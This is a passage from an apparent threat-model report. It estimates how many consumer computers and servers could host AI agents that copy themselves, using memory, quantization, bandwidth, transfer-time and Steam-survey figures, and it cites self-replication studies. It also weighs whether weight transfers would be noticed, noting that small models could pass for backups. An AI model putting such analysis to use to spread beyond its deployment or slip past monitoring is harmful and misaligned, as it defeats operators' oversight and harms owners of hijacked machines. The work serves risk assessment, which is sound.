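| 80 GB model | 68 to 72 GB | 2.1 GB (assumed) | 8.6 GB (assumed) | 1 GB | 71 to 82 GB | One 80 GB card |
| Trillion-class model | 1,560 GB | 0.9 GB | 3.6 GB | 20 to 24 GB | About 1,590 GB | Three servers with eight 80 GB cards each |

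The cache figures for the 80 GB model assume that it needs as much per token as the 27B model.

A 24 GB card can hold the 27B model and about 108,000 tokens of text, or twice as many with an 8-bit cache. A 32 GB card can hold the model and about 230,000 tokens, close to the model's limit. For this model, it therefore has nearly as much usable room for text as the 80 GB cards in Palisade's tests. The more important question is how much ability the model loses at 4 bits.

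The 80 GB model leaves 7 to 11 GB of its card free for text, which is enough for roughly 100,000 to 170,000 tokens but not for a second agent with a long text of its own.

Kimi needs at least 20 cards, but data-centre servers commonly hold eight each, so in practice it needs 24. A data centre with 1,800 such cards could therefore run about 75 copies, fewer than the 100 that the weight formula gives.

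These thresholds refer to memory available to the model. The operating system and the display use some of a machine's memory, particularly on a computer with unified memory, so a Mac sold with 24 GB has less than that for a model.

### What quantization costs in quality

All three thresholds assume 4-bit weights, so anyone using them for an estimate should also check whether the model still works as well as the version in the published tests. Researchers usually find that 4-bit quantization lowers scores on ordinary benchmarks by a point or two. The loss could be larger for agents, since they make many decisions in a row and each depends on the last.

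*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of several models on τ²-bench, which tests whether an agent can solve a simulated customer's problem by using tools over a long conversation. Qwen3.6-27B showed no measurable loss at 4 bits. Its score went from 53.3 to 54.2 percent on retail problems and from 96.3 to 96.9 percent on telecoms problems, over 456 conversations in each setting.

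The 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B also nearly matched the original's telecoms score, at 65.4 percent compared with 66.7, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, so the model usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues rescored the results with a limit of two failed calls, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind the original. On a hijacked machine, a failed command can break something or alert the owner, so a benchmark that allows ten failed calls could overstate how well some quantized models would do there.

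Mehboob and colleagues tested four older coding models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on competition programming problems. Each agent could run its program up to five times and revise it. None of the models showed a statistically significant loss when quantized to 4 bits, but they solved so few problems that the test could easily have missed a real loss. The share of problems solved by the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 13.9 percent to about 11 percent, a drop of more than a fifth. With one quantization method, the number of problems the smallest model solved without a test run fell from 17 to none, while the number it solved after at least one test run rose from 10 to 25. Its final score was about the same, but an agent that needs more attempts takes longer, which matters on a slow machine.

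Dong and colleagues tested compressed models on twelve kinds of agent task and got the least favourable result. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that their 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent on tool use and 10 to 15 percent on realistic applications.

The size of the loss thus depends on the model. The best evidence for the 27B reference model, Qwen3.8-27B, is Jang and colleagues' result for Qwen3.6-27B, which supports counting machines that can run the 4-bit version. The result may not carry over exactly, since the older Qwen3.5-27B kept its score at 4 bits but more often called tools it did not have. For an untested model, an analyst could reasonably assume a loss of up to 15 percent on realistic work. Kimi K3 is released in a 4-bit format, so running it at 4 bits requires no further compression. None of these measurements covered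 agent tasks below 4 bits, so they do not support counting 8 GB or 12 GB cards on the basis that they could run a 2-bit or 3-bit version.

### How fast a model can write

To write one token, the computer has to read every active weight from memory. It does very little arithmetic with each weight, so the chip generally spends most of its time waiting for data. The speed limit is therefore roughly:

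tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

When a computer runs many conversations at once, it can use each weight for all of them before fetching the next, so arithmetic may eventually become the limit. Doubleword's *ZeroDP* estimates that an H100, a data-centre GPU, has room for only about 350 short requests alongside a 30-billion-parameter model, and that even these are too few to keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. Arithmetic is therefore far from being the limit for an agent working alone.

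At 4 bits per parameter, the dense 27-billion-parameter model reads 13.5 GB from memory for each token. The 122-billion-parameter model reads only its 10 billion active parameters, or about 5 GB, although all 61 GB must be in memory.

| Reference model | Read per token | Limit at 100 GB/s | Limit at 1,000 GB/s | Time for a million tokens at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model | 13.5 GB | 7 tokens/s | 74 tokens/s | 38 hours |
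| 80 GB model | 5 GB | 20 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s | 14 hours |
| Trillion-class model | 52 GB | 2 tokens/s | 19 tokens/s | 6 days |

The lower bandwidth is about what a good desktop computer gets from its ordinary RAM, and the higher one is typical of a large gaming card.

Actual speeds are usually lower than the calculated limit. The computer also has to read the cache for every token, and with 131,072 tokens of text this cuts the 27B model's limit at 100 GB/s from 7.4 to about 4.5 tokens a second. Moving data between chips or machines also takes time. Alpha Insights, a technology blog, describes a January 2026 test in which Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and 32 billion active, on two linked Macs with 512 GB of memory each, and got 24 tokens a second. At 4 bits the model reads 16 GB per token, and each Mac can read about 819 GB a second, so the limit was about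 51 tokens a second if the two machines took turns. One test is weak evidence, but halving the calculated limit seems prudent.

Some models can exceed the limit by predicting several tokens ahead and then checking them all in a single pass through the weights. Alibaba Cloud lists Qwen3.6-27B as trained for multi-token prediction. The gain depends on how often the predictions are right.

The speed an agent needs depends on its task. At 10 tokens a second, a million tokens of output take about 28 hours, and at 1 token a second they take more than 11 days. A person waiting for an answer would find either rate frustratingly slow, but an agent with days to work, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, could still complete some work. An estimate should state its minimum speed, because many more machines can reach 1 token a second than 20.

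### The cost of reading long inputs

When a model reads its input, it can process many tokens together, so it loads its weights far less often than when it writes, and the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 54 billion for the 27B model, so an input of 32,768 tokens takes about 1,800 trillion operations. A graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish in 18 seconds, while a processor that sustains 1 trillion would need half an hour.

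Agents tend to read a lot, including files, web pages and the output of every command they run. With the cache, the model normally has to process only new text. If the program restarts, or the harness rewrites the record of earlier steps, the model may have to read everything again. Two computers with the same memory bandwidth can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, and an estimate based on writing speed alone will overrate machines without a graphics processor.

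### Running from ordinary RAM or from disk

The table applies the bandwidth formula to typical RAM and disks. The speeds are upper limits and assume that the computer reads all of the model's weights from one place.

| Where the weights are | Approximate bandwidth | 27B model | 80 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer desktop RAM (two channels of DDR5) | 90 GB/s | 7 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s |
| Older desktop RAM (two channels of DDR4) | 51 GB/s | 4 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s |
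| Fast solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 1 token every 2 seconds | 1.4 tokens/s |
| Hard disk | 0.15 GB/s | 1 token every 90 seconds | 1 token every 33 seconds |

A desktop with 96 GB of ordinary RAM and no graphics card could hold the 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and generate up to 18 tokens a second, more than twice its speed with the much smaller 27B model. A count that includes only machines with large graphics cards would miss such desktops. However, few desktops have that much RAM, and processing long inputs would be slow.

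Many computers could split a model between two kinds of memory. The time per token is then the time to read one part plus the time to read the other. Suppose a gaming computer keeps 10 GB of the 27B model on a graphics card that reads 500 GB a second, and the other 3.5 GB in RAM that reads 50 GB a second. Each token takes at least 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09 seconds, so the limit is about 11 tokens a second. A card with 12 GB of memory may therefore still be useful to an agent, even though it can't hold the whole 13.5 GB model.

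Splitting a model between RAM and disk works much less well. With 10 GB in RAM at 100 GB/s and 3.5 GB on a fast solid-state drive, each token takes 0.6 seconds, so moving about a quarter of the weights to the drive cuts the speed from 7.4 tokens a second to 1.7. With all of the weights on the drive, a million tokens would take 22 days. For most purposes, a machine that has to run the model from disk should not count as capable of hosting it.

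Even a machine with enough memory has to load the weights from disk when the model starts. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops the inference program SGLang, reports that DeepSeek-R1, which takes up about 600 GB, typically takes several minutes to load from a local disk and up to tens of minutes from remote storage. A 27B model at 4 bits loads from a fast drive in a few seconds, so restarting it adds little delay beyond the time needed to process its text again.

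### Disk space and transfer time

The disk has to hold the weights and the inference program, which can itself take up several gigabytes. About 25 GB of free space is enough for the 27B model and about 80 GB for the 122B model. A computer with enough memory for either model usually has that much disk space, so storage rarely changes how many machines qualify. Kimi needs about 1.6 TB, which is a lot for a personal computer but not for a data centre.

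Transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. The 27B model's 13.5 GB file is 108 billion bits, which takes 5,400 seconds, or 90 minutes, to transfer at 20 megabits a second (Mbit/s).

| Weights | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model, 13.5 GB | 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 122-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, 61 GB | 7 hours | 81 minutes | 8 minutes | 49 seconds |
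| The same model at 8 bits, 119 GB | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1.4 TB | 6.5 days | 31 hours | 3 hours | 19 minutes |

Real files take 10 to 20 percent longer because of their extra size. The slower end of the connection sets the speed, and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. Copying a model from one home computer to another could therefore take hours, even if both owners pay for fast downloads. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the public site where developers publish open models, rather than from another infected machine, so the transfer time depended mainly on the new machine's download speed.

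Transfers failed more often with the larger model in those experiments. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights successfully in all 27 attempts that reached the copying stage, and the 11 that failed did so later, while starting the inference program. The 122-billion-parameter model copied its weights in 9 of 12 attempts against the first target and 22 of 49 against the second. Air and colleagues list transfer timeouts among the typical causes of failure. The two models differed in other ways, so size may not explain the whole gap.

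### Whether anyone would notice the transfer

The Guardian's report on Palisade's study in May 2026 quoted the objection that moving 100 GB across a company network is conspicuous. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts similarly expected hundreds of gigabytes of model files to produce a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told the site that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly copy itself at present.

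Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect such a transfer, but doubt that they would do so in time, because large model files are routine traffic in organisations that work with AI and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. They cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Mandiant's median covers intrusions in general. Few of those involve sending 100 GB to a new machine, so a company might notice such a transfer much sooner. Also, in most of Palisade's runs the weights moved between two isolated environments on a single server and never crossed a company network.

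The objection is weaker for smaller models. The 100 GB figure fits the 122-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. The 27B model at 4 bits is about an eighth of that size, smaller than many computer games. On an office network where someone monitors traffic volumes, a 15 GB download to an ordinary desktop might still stand out, but it could also pass for a backup or a large software installation. Nobody monitors traffic in most homes, although the owner may notice that the internet is slow during a 90-minute transfer that fills the connection.

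Very large transfers are normal inside AI data centres. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a way to send new weights for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, to the machines that run it in 7.2 seconds instead of 53. Developers repeat this step throughout training, so another terabyte moving within such a cluster would hardly stand out by its size. A terabyte leaving the cluster for an outside address would be more noticeable, and an agent would have to send one to spread from one organisation's data centre to another's.

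The objection is therefore strongest for the two larger reference models when their weights have to cross a monitored boundary, and fairly weak for a 27B model on home computers. It doesn't affect whether a machine is capable, so it belongs among the later discounts, with a different rate for each kind of network.

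## Counting personal computers with graphics cards and Apple-silicon Macs

Roughly 5 million PCs have a graphics card that can hold the whole 27B model, and about 12 million Macs have enough memory for it. About 32 million more PCs could run the model by keeping part of it in ordinary RAM. These estimates have wide margins of error because no company publishes how many computers in use have a given amount of fast memory. The best evidence comes from Valve's monthly survey of users of Steam, its online game store, but that survey appears to have overstated graphics memory for much of 2026.

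### What the Steam survey shows

Each month Valve asks a sample of Steam users for permission to record their hardware. In July 2026, 16 GB became the most common amount of graphics memory among the surveyed systems for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026) reports that 25.9 percent had 16 GB and 25.32 percent had 8 GB. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that 12.88 percent had 12 GB and 5.43 percent had 24 GB. About 36 percent had 16 GB or more, according to TechRadar (2026).

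By November much of that had reversed. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports 17.07 percent at 16 GB and 35.01 percent at 8 GB. The table compares these two months with the full results for November 2025 (Valve, 2025) and September 2026 (Valve, 2026).

| Graphics memory | November 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 33.4% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
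| 12 GB | 19.2% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 8.1% | 25.9% | 27.2% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 2.2% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 12 GB or more | 30.1% | At least 44% | 50.1% | At least 40% |
| 16 GB or more | 10.9% | About 36% | 37.1% | At least 19% |
| 24 GB or more | 2.8% | At least 5.4% | 7.4% | At least 2.3% |

Steam figures from a single autumn therefore put the share of systems with at least 24 GB, the threshold for holding the 27B model entirely in fast memory, anywhere from 2.3 to 7.4 percent. The actual share did not fall by two-thirds between September and November, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

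### Why the higher figures are probably wrong

In February 2026, Valve corrected misreported graphics memory in a test version of Steam, according to *Steam addresses issue misrepresenting VRAM data in hardware surveys* (Saha, 2026). For computers with more than one graphics processor, that version also began to report only the one with the most memory. Valve did not say how inaccurate the earlier figures were.

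The share of systems with 16 GB was 6.8 percent in August 2025, so it nearly quadrupled in eleven months. Some of that increase came from new hardware. The survey also lists individual graphics cards, which can be used to check the memory figures. In November 2025, cards sold only with 16 GB were in 6.2 percent of systems. Models sold with either 8 or 16 GB were in another 3.8 percent, so the true share at 16 GB was probably between 6 and 10 percent, which is consistent with the memory table's 8.1 percent.

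The same check fails for September 2026. Cards sold only with 16 GB made up 8.1 percent, and models sold in two memory sizes made up another 7.3 percent. Even if all the cards in the second group had been the larger version, the total would have been 15.4 percent, compared with 27.2 percent in the memory table. The combined share of these cards had grown by about 5 percentage points since the previous November, while the memory table's figure had grown by 19.

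The gap is larger still for cards with 24 GB or more. The four listed, Nvidia's RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX, together made up 1.8 percent of systems in September, less than a quarter of the 7.4 percent in the memory table. The table also had 1 percent of systems with 22 GB and 0.5 percent with 64 GB, although no mainstream gaming card comes with either amount.

HotHardware suspects that the 16 GB figure includes many integrated graphics processors, which are built into the main processor and use system RAM, and that Steam sometimes mistakes system RAM for VRAM. TweakTown (2026) also notes that the figures cover both integrated and discrete graphics (separate chips with their own memory). But integrated graphics can't explain the whole gap, since those that Valve lists by name made up only about 11 percent of systems in September.

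Computers with both an integrated graphics processor and a graphics card probably explain much of the rest. Windows normally lets an integrated processor borrow up to half of the system's RAM, which is 16 GB on a computer with 32 GB. If Steam counts that as graphics memory and reports only the larger of the two amounts, such a computer with a 12 GB card will appear to have 16 GB. This would explain why listed cards that normally have 12 GB made up 15.8 percent of systems in the September data, but the memory table had only 13.1 percent at 12 GB. Valve has not confirmed this.

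The November reversal also casts doubt on the earlier figures. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the share of 16 GB cards fell by 9.28 points in a month, to 17.7 percent, while 8 GB and 12 GB each gained about 8 points. The list of individual cards showed no such change, and the site suggests a reporting bug. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the swing looks like a sampling error or a change in detection. The November figures are much closer to what the card list implies, so they are the better basis for an estimate.

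However, the card list can omit common cards. Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that AMD's RX 9070 XT, a 16 GB card, went on sale in March 2025 but first appeared in the list in May 2026, already at 1.35 percent. Valve doesn't publish the share a card needs to get onto the list. Totals from the list are therefore minimums, and the true share of systems with 24 GB or more is probably somewhat above 1.8 percent. Adding the RTX 5090's 0.4 percent in September to November's 2.3 percent at 24 GB gives 2.7 percent, a reasonable central estimate.

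### Which graphics cards can run the 27B model

A 16 GB card can barely hold the 27B model, because an actual 4-bit file takes up 15.9 GB. That leaves almost nothing for the key-value cache, the inference program and the display, which together need about 4 GB when the model is processing 32,768 tokens. A 3-bit version would fit, but nobody has shown that it works well enough for an agent. The alternative is to keep about 12 GB of the weights on the card and the other 3.9 GB in ordinary RAM.

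How well this works depends on both kinds of memory. The table uses the makers' bandwidth figures for some current and recent Nvidia cards and assumes that 4 GB of each card's memory is unavailable for weights. The speeds are upper limits calculated from the real file size, and a computer might reach half of them.

| Graphics card | VRAM | Memory bandwidth | Weights left in RAM | Limit with newer RAM (90 GB/s) | Limit with older RAM (51 GB/s) |
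|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | None | 113 tokens/s | 113 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | None | 63 tokens/s | 63 tokens/s |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 896 GB/s | 3.9 GB | 18 tokens/s | 11 tokens/s |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 7.9 GB | 10 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | 448 GB/s | 11.9 GB | 7 tokens/s | 4 tokens/s |
| No graphics card | None | None | 15.9 GB | 6 tokens/s | 3 tokens/s |

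A 16 GB card is still useful with either type of RAM, even when a quarter of the weights are in RAM. A 12 GB card is useful mainly with the newer type, and an 8 GB card adds little to what the processor could do alone.

Longer texts leave less room on the card for the model's weights. With 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 8.6 GB, so a 16 GB card has room for only 5.5 GB of weights. The RTX 5070 Ti's limit then falls to about 8 tokens a second with the newer RAM. A 24 GB card loses much less speed because nearly all the weights still fit. An estimate of hosts for an agent that keeps long records of its work should therefore count only cards with 24 GB or more.

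The counts below use a minimum of 7.5 tokens a second, or perhaps 3 to 4 in practice. At 3 to 4 tokens a second, an agent writes about 300,000 tokens a day, enough for a task that can take days.

### From Steam users to all PCs

Multiplying these shares by the number of PCs in the world gives implausibly high counts. Microsoft reported more than 1.4 billion active Windows devices in 2025. If 36 percent of them had 16 GB of graphics memory, that would be about 500 million machines. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards of every size shipped in 2024, so 500 million cards would equal about 14 years of total shipments at that rate.

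The multiplication fails because people who play games are far more likely than others to own a graphics card, and office computers seldom have Steam installed. Intel's integrated graphics are in most of the world's PCs, yet Intel accounted for only 8 percent of graphics processors on Steam in November, according to Judd. Nvidia, which mostly sells discrete cards, had 72.3 percent.

The sample of gamers also changes from month to month. Between August and September 2026, the share using Steam in Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 points to 31.4 percent, and the RTX 5070's share rose from 3.6 to 5.9 percent. By November the card's share was back down to 3.7 percent. The share of systems with 32 GB of RAM fell from 42.2 percent in September to 37.4 percent in November. Almost nobody removes memory from a working computer, so Valve must have reached a different mix of people. Averaging several months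 would reduce this noise, but it would not correct a fault in how Steam measures memory.

In Valve's September survey, 1.9 percent of systems were Macs and 3.1 percent ran Linux, including handheld consoles such as Valve's Steam Deck. Macs and handhelds use a single pool of memory for the processor and graphics, so their reported graphics memory is not comparable to a gaming card's. Removing these machines changes the totals only slightly, but they can distort the small groups at 20 GB and above.

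A better method is to apply the survey's percentages only to PCs that run Steam, then add an estimate for other PCs. Valve reported 132 million monthly active users for 2021, and Steam has grown since. Some users have two computers and others share one, so the number of machines could be higher or lower than the number of users. A range of 130 to 200 million Steam PCs seems reasonable, with a central estimate of 150 million.

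If 2.7 percent of 150 million Steam PCs have a card with 24 GB or more, that is about 4 million machines. Engineers, film editors and AI developers also own such cards and may never open Steam. Adding one million for them, which is a guess, brings the central estimate to 5 million. The low estimate of 2.3 million uses the 1.8 percent from the card list and adds nothing for PCs outside Steam. The high estimate replaces the RTX 5090's own share with September's share of 32 GB cards (1.4 percent), which raises the total share to 3.7 percent. With 200 million Steam PCs and 2.5 million others, that comes to about 10 million.

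Shipments provide a rough check. People have bought about 210 million desktop graphics cards, roughly 35 million a year, in the six years since Nvidia launched the RTX 3090, its first mainstream gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Five million would be a little over 2 percent of that total, which is plausible for cards that have mostly cost well over $1,000, although many of the 210 million are no longer in use.

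The share of PCs with 16 GB cards is 8 to 15 percent in the September card list and about 17 percent in the November memory table. Twelve percent of 150 million PCs is 18 million, and adding 2 million others gives 20 million. For 12 GB cards, a central estimate of 16 percent gives 24 million PCs, but only those with the newer, faster RAM reach the minimum speed. Valve doesn't report the type of RAM. If half of the 24 million have the faster type, 12 million qualify.

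Steam's survey may miss a few capable machines. It now reports only the graphics processor with the most memory, so a PC with two 12 GB cards appears to have 12 GB, even though an inference program can split a model between them. Few gamers own two cards, because modern games rarely use the second, so the undercount mainly affects hobbyists who run AI models at home.

### Office laptops and "AI PCs"

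Most PCs have no discrete graphics processor. If about 300 million of the 1.4 billion Windows machines have one, the other 1.1 billion rely on integrated graphics and ordinary RAM. The 300 million is a rough estimate, based on the assumption that people buy about as many laptops with discrete graphics as desktop cards and keep both for four or five years.

A computer with 32 GB of RAM can hold the 27B model and still run Windows. About half of all systems on Steam had at least that much in September, but the share among office machines is surely far lower, since companies commonly buy laptops with 8 or 16 GB. If 7 percent of the 1.1 billion have 32 GB or more, about 75 million could hold the model. At 3 percent the total would be about 30 million, and at 15 percent it would be about 165 million.

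Those 75 million machines would outnumber all the others in this section that can run the model, so including them can more than double the final count. There is a good case for leaving them out, because they write at no more than about 3 to 6 tokens a second and read long inputs very slowly. A laptop that runs at full power for hours also gets hot and loud, and its owner can hardly use it for anything else. However, they would count for an agent that needs only one answer every few hours.

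The newest laptops come closer to the minimum. Some have memory soldered beside the processor with a bandwidth of about 136 GB/s, which would allow 8 or 9 tokens a second. But with 32 GB of RAM, the integrated graphics processor can normally use only 16 GB, less than the 19 GB the 27B model needs, so the main processor has to handle the rest, more slowly.

Shipments of "AI PCs" are a poor measure of how many PCs could host an AI agent. Gartner, a market research firm, forecast in 2025 that companies would ship about 78 million AI PCs that year and 143 million in 2026, a total of 221 million. Computer makers use the term "AI PC" for a PC with a neural processing unit, a chip that runs small AI models without using much power but adds neither memory nor bandwidth. Microsoft's Copilot+ label, one of the stricter definitions, requires only 16 GB of RAM, too little for the 27B model at 4 bits.

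A few PCs do have large pools of unified memory. Computers with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor have up to 128 GB with a bandwidth of 256 GB/s, and Windows can assign 96 GB of that memory to graphics. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, has 128 GB at 273 GB/s. Both can hold the 80 GB model and could write up to about 50 tokens a second with it. Neither company publishes sales figures, but the machines are expensive and specialised, so the total number is probably in the hundreds of thousands.

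Ordinary desktops are the other PCs that could run the 80 GB model. The model needs 71 to 82 GB in total, so in practice the computer must have at least 96 GB of RAM. In Valve's September results, 0.53 percent of systems had more than 64 GB, which is about 800,000 of 150 million. Most of these presumably also have a graphics card, which can speed up reading long inputs even if it holds only a small part of the model. Adding an allowance of 700,000 for professional workstations and PCs with unified memory raises the central estimate to 1.5 million.

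### How much of a Mac's memory a model can use

Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own chips in November 2020. Because these Apple-silicon Macs have unified memory, a laptop with 64 GB can run models that would not fit on any gaming card.

A Mac with 64 GB of memory can't use all of it to run a model. By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use about two-thirds of the memory on Macs with less memory and three-quarters on those with more, and keeps the rest for the system and other programs. An administrator can raise the limit, but this may make the computer slow or unstable. A 24 GB Mac has about 16 GB available for a model, which is too little for the 27B model, while a 32 GB Mac has about 21 GB. A 24 GB Mac is therefore like a PC with a 16 GB graphics card, except that it has no separate system memory to hold the part of a model that doesn't fit.

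Bandwidth varies even more than memory. Apple sells each generation of chip in up to four classes, and its published specifications for the first four generations, M1 to M4, give these ranges:

| Chip class | Memory bandwidth | Largest memory option | Limit for the 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (M1 to M4) | 68 to 120 GB/s | 16 to 32 GB | 4 to 8 tokens/s |
| Pro | 150 to 273 GB/s | 32 to 64 GB | 9 to 17 tokens/s |
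| Max | 300 to 546 GB/s | 64 to 128 GB | 19 to 34 tokens/s |
| Ultra | 800 to 819 GB/s | 128 to 512 GB | 50 to 52 tokens/s |

Among the basic chips, only the M4 was available with 32 GB of memory. It can generate at most about 7.5 tokens a second, the minimum speed used here. This is not much faster than a good desktop PC without a graphics card, but the M4's graphics processor processes long inputs far more quickly. Its successor, the M5, has a memory bandwidth of 153 GB/s and can generate nearly 10 tokens a second.

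Macs matter for the 80 GB model because of the Max and Ultra chips. A 96 GB Mac has about 72 GB available for a model, so the smaller 4-bit files would fit but leave room for only a short text. A 128 GB Mac has more than enough memory. Reading 5 GB per token, even the slowest Max chip could generate at most 60 tokens a second.

### How many Macs are in use

Apple publishes almost nothing that helps count Apple-silicon Macs. After its 2018 financial year, it stopped reporting how many Macs it sells. In January 2026 it said it had more than 2.5 billion active devices, but not how many were Macs. It has never published sales by memory size.

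Without sales figures, this count relies on estimates by market research firms, which put Mac shipments at roughly 21 to 29 million a year since 2021, or about 150 million over six years. Perhaps 10 to 15 million of those still had Intel processors, and owners have since lost, broken or retired others. A reasonable central estimate is about 120 million Apple-silicon Macs in use, with a range of 90 to 145 million.

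The Steam survey is of little use for counting Macs. They made up 1.92 percent of its systems in September, or about 3 million of 150 million, and the survey covers only the minority of Mac owners who play games on them. Its list of graphics processors also does not separate Apple's chips reliably. It puts "Apple M2" at 1.74 percent of all systems, which would mean that nine out of ten Macs on Steam had that chip, so Steam probably gives several chips the same name. Valve's page can filter results by operating system, so an analyst could look up how much memory Mac gamers have and treat that as an upper bound for Mac owners in general.

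The split by memory size has to be estimated from Apple's price lists and some judgement. Until October 2024, when Apple raised the minimum to 16 GB, the cheapest MacBook Air, iMac and Mac mini came with 8 GB, and another 8 GB cost $200. Many buyers, including schools and companies that order in bulk, took the standard version. About 100 million of the 150 million Macs were sold before the change. If 60 percent of those had 8 GB, then 8 GB Macs made up 40 percent of all sales, and the table uses the same share for Macs still in use.

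| Memory | Available to a model by default | Assumed share of Macs | Number of Macs | Largest reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | About 5 GB | 40% | 48 million | None |
| 16 or 18 GB | 11 to 12 GB | 44% | 53 million | None |
| 24 GB | 16 GB | 6% | 7 million | None, unless someone raises the limit |
| 32 to 48 GB | 21 to 36 GB | 7.5% | 9 million | 27B model |
| 64 GB | 48 GB | 1.7% | 2 million | 27B model |
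| 96 GB or more | 72 GB or more | 0.8% | 1 million | 80 GB model |

The shares for the larger sizes are the least certain. They assume that most MacBook Pro buyers choose a standard version, which has mostly had 16 to 24 GB, and that few people pay for 96 GB or more. Nobody outside Apple can check these assumptions well. Whatever the exact shares, about nine in ten Apple-silicon Macs probably have too little memory for the 27B model, so a count that treats all 120 million as possible hosts is about ten times too high.

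Newer Macs will slowly increase the number of capable machines, but by less than the increase to 16 GB of memory suggests. A 16 GB Mac has about 11 GB available for the model, which needs 19 GB. The number will grow mainly as people buy Macs with 32 GB or more, or if developers produce a smaller model that is good enough.

### Estimates for each reference model

A single PC or Mac can't realistically host Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs about 1.6 TB of memory. Ordinary desktop PCs support at most 256 GB of RAM, and Macs have had at most 512 GB. Four Macs with 512 GB each would let a model use 1,536 GB by default, slightly less than Kimi's weights alone, so an owner would have to link five or raise the default memory limit on four. Some professional workstations accept 2 TB of RAM, but they are closer to servers in price and design.

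The table gives the number of capable machines of each kind, whether or not an agent could get onto them.

| Model and hardware | Low | Central | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model, PC with a card of 24 GB or more | 2.3 million | 5 million | 10 million | 1.8%, 2.7% or 3.7% of 130, 150 or 200 million Steam PCs, plus 0, 1 or 2.5 million others |
| 27B model, PC with a 16 GB card and part of the model in RAM | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million | 8%, 12% or 17% of the same Steam PCs, plus 0, 2 or 6 million others |
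| 27B model, PC with a 12 GB card and part of the model in RAM | 4 million | 12 million | 32 million | 13%, 16% or 21% of the same Steam PCs, of which a quarter, half or three-quarters have fast enough RAM |
| 27B model, Mac | 4.5 million | 12 million | 23 million | 5%, 10% or 16% of 90, 120 or 145 million Macs; the high figure includes those with 24 GB |
| 80 GB model, PC | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 4 million | About 0.5% to 0.6% of Steam PCs have over 64 GB of RAM; the rest is an allowance for workstations and unified memory |
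| 80 GB model, Mac | 0.3 million | 1 million | 3 million | 0.3%, 0.8% or 2% of Macs have 96 GB or more |
| Trillion-class model, PC or Mac | 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Only linked Macs or specialised workstations have enough memory |
| *Left out:* 27B model, PC with 32 GB of RAM and no graphics card | 30 million | 75 million | 165 million | 3%, 7% or 15% of 1.1 billion PCs; below the minimum speed |

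For the 27B model, the central figures add up to 17 million machines that can hold it entirely in fast memory, or 49 million including PCs that keep part of it in RAM. The larger number is about 3 percent of Windows PCs and Apple-silicon Macs in use. Nearly all machines that can run the 80 GB model can also run the 27B model, so adding the rows for different models would count many machines twice.

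The low column combines assumptions that all err low, and the high column assumptions that all err high, so both extremes are unlikely. The biggest uncertainty for PCs is how many have a 16 GB graphics card, which Valve could largely settle by reporting discrete and integrated graphics separately. The biggest uncertainty for Macs is the share with 32 GB of memory or more, which only Apple knows.

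## Counting servers and data-centre GPUs

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has shipped about 16 million data-centre GPUs since early 2022, and nearly all of them have enough memory for the 80 GB model. These GPUs sit in only about 1.5 million servers and racks, and five American companies own more than half of them. The world also has perhaps 70 million servers without GPUs, many of which could run the two smaller reference models slowly.

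An analyst should count three groups separately:

- **Ordinary servers** have no GPU. They run websites, databases and business software.
- **Small GPU servers** hold one to four cards and belong mostly to companies, universities and hospitals.
- **Large clusters** belong to cloud and AI companies, which link thousands of GPUs in servers of eight or racks of 72.

### How many GPUs Nvidia has sold

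Guan and colleagues, who built the research worm, estimated that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs had shipped over four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. They based this on $472 billion of revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Dividing revenue by price gives 12 to 19 million, slightly below their range.

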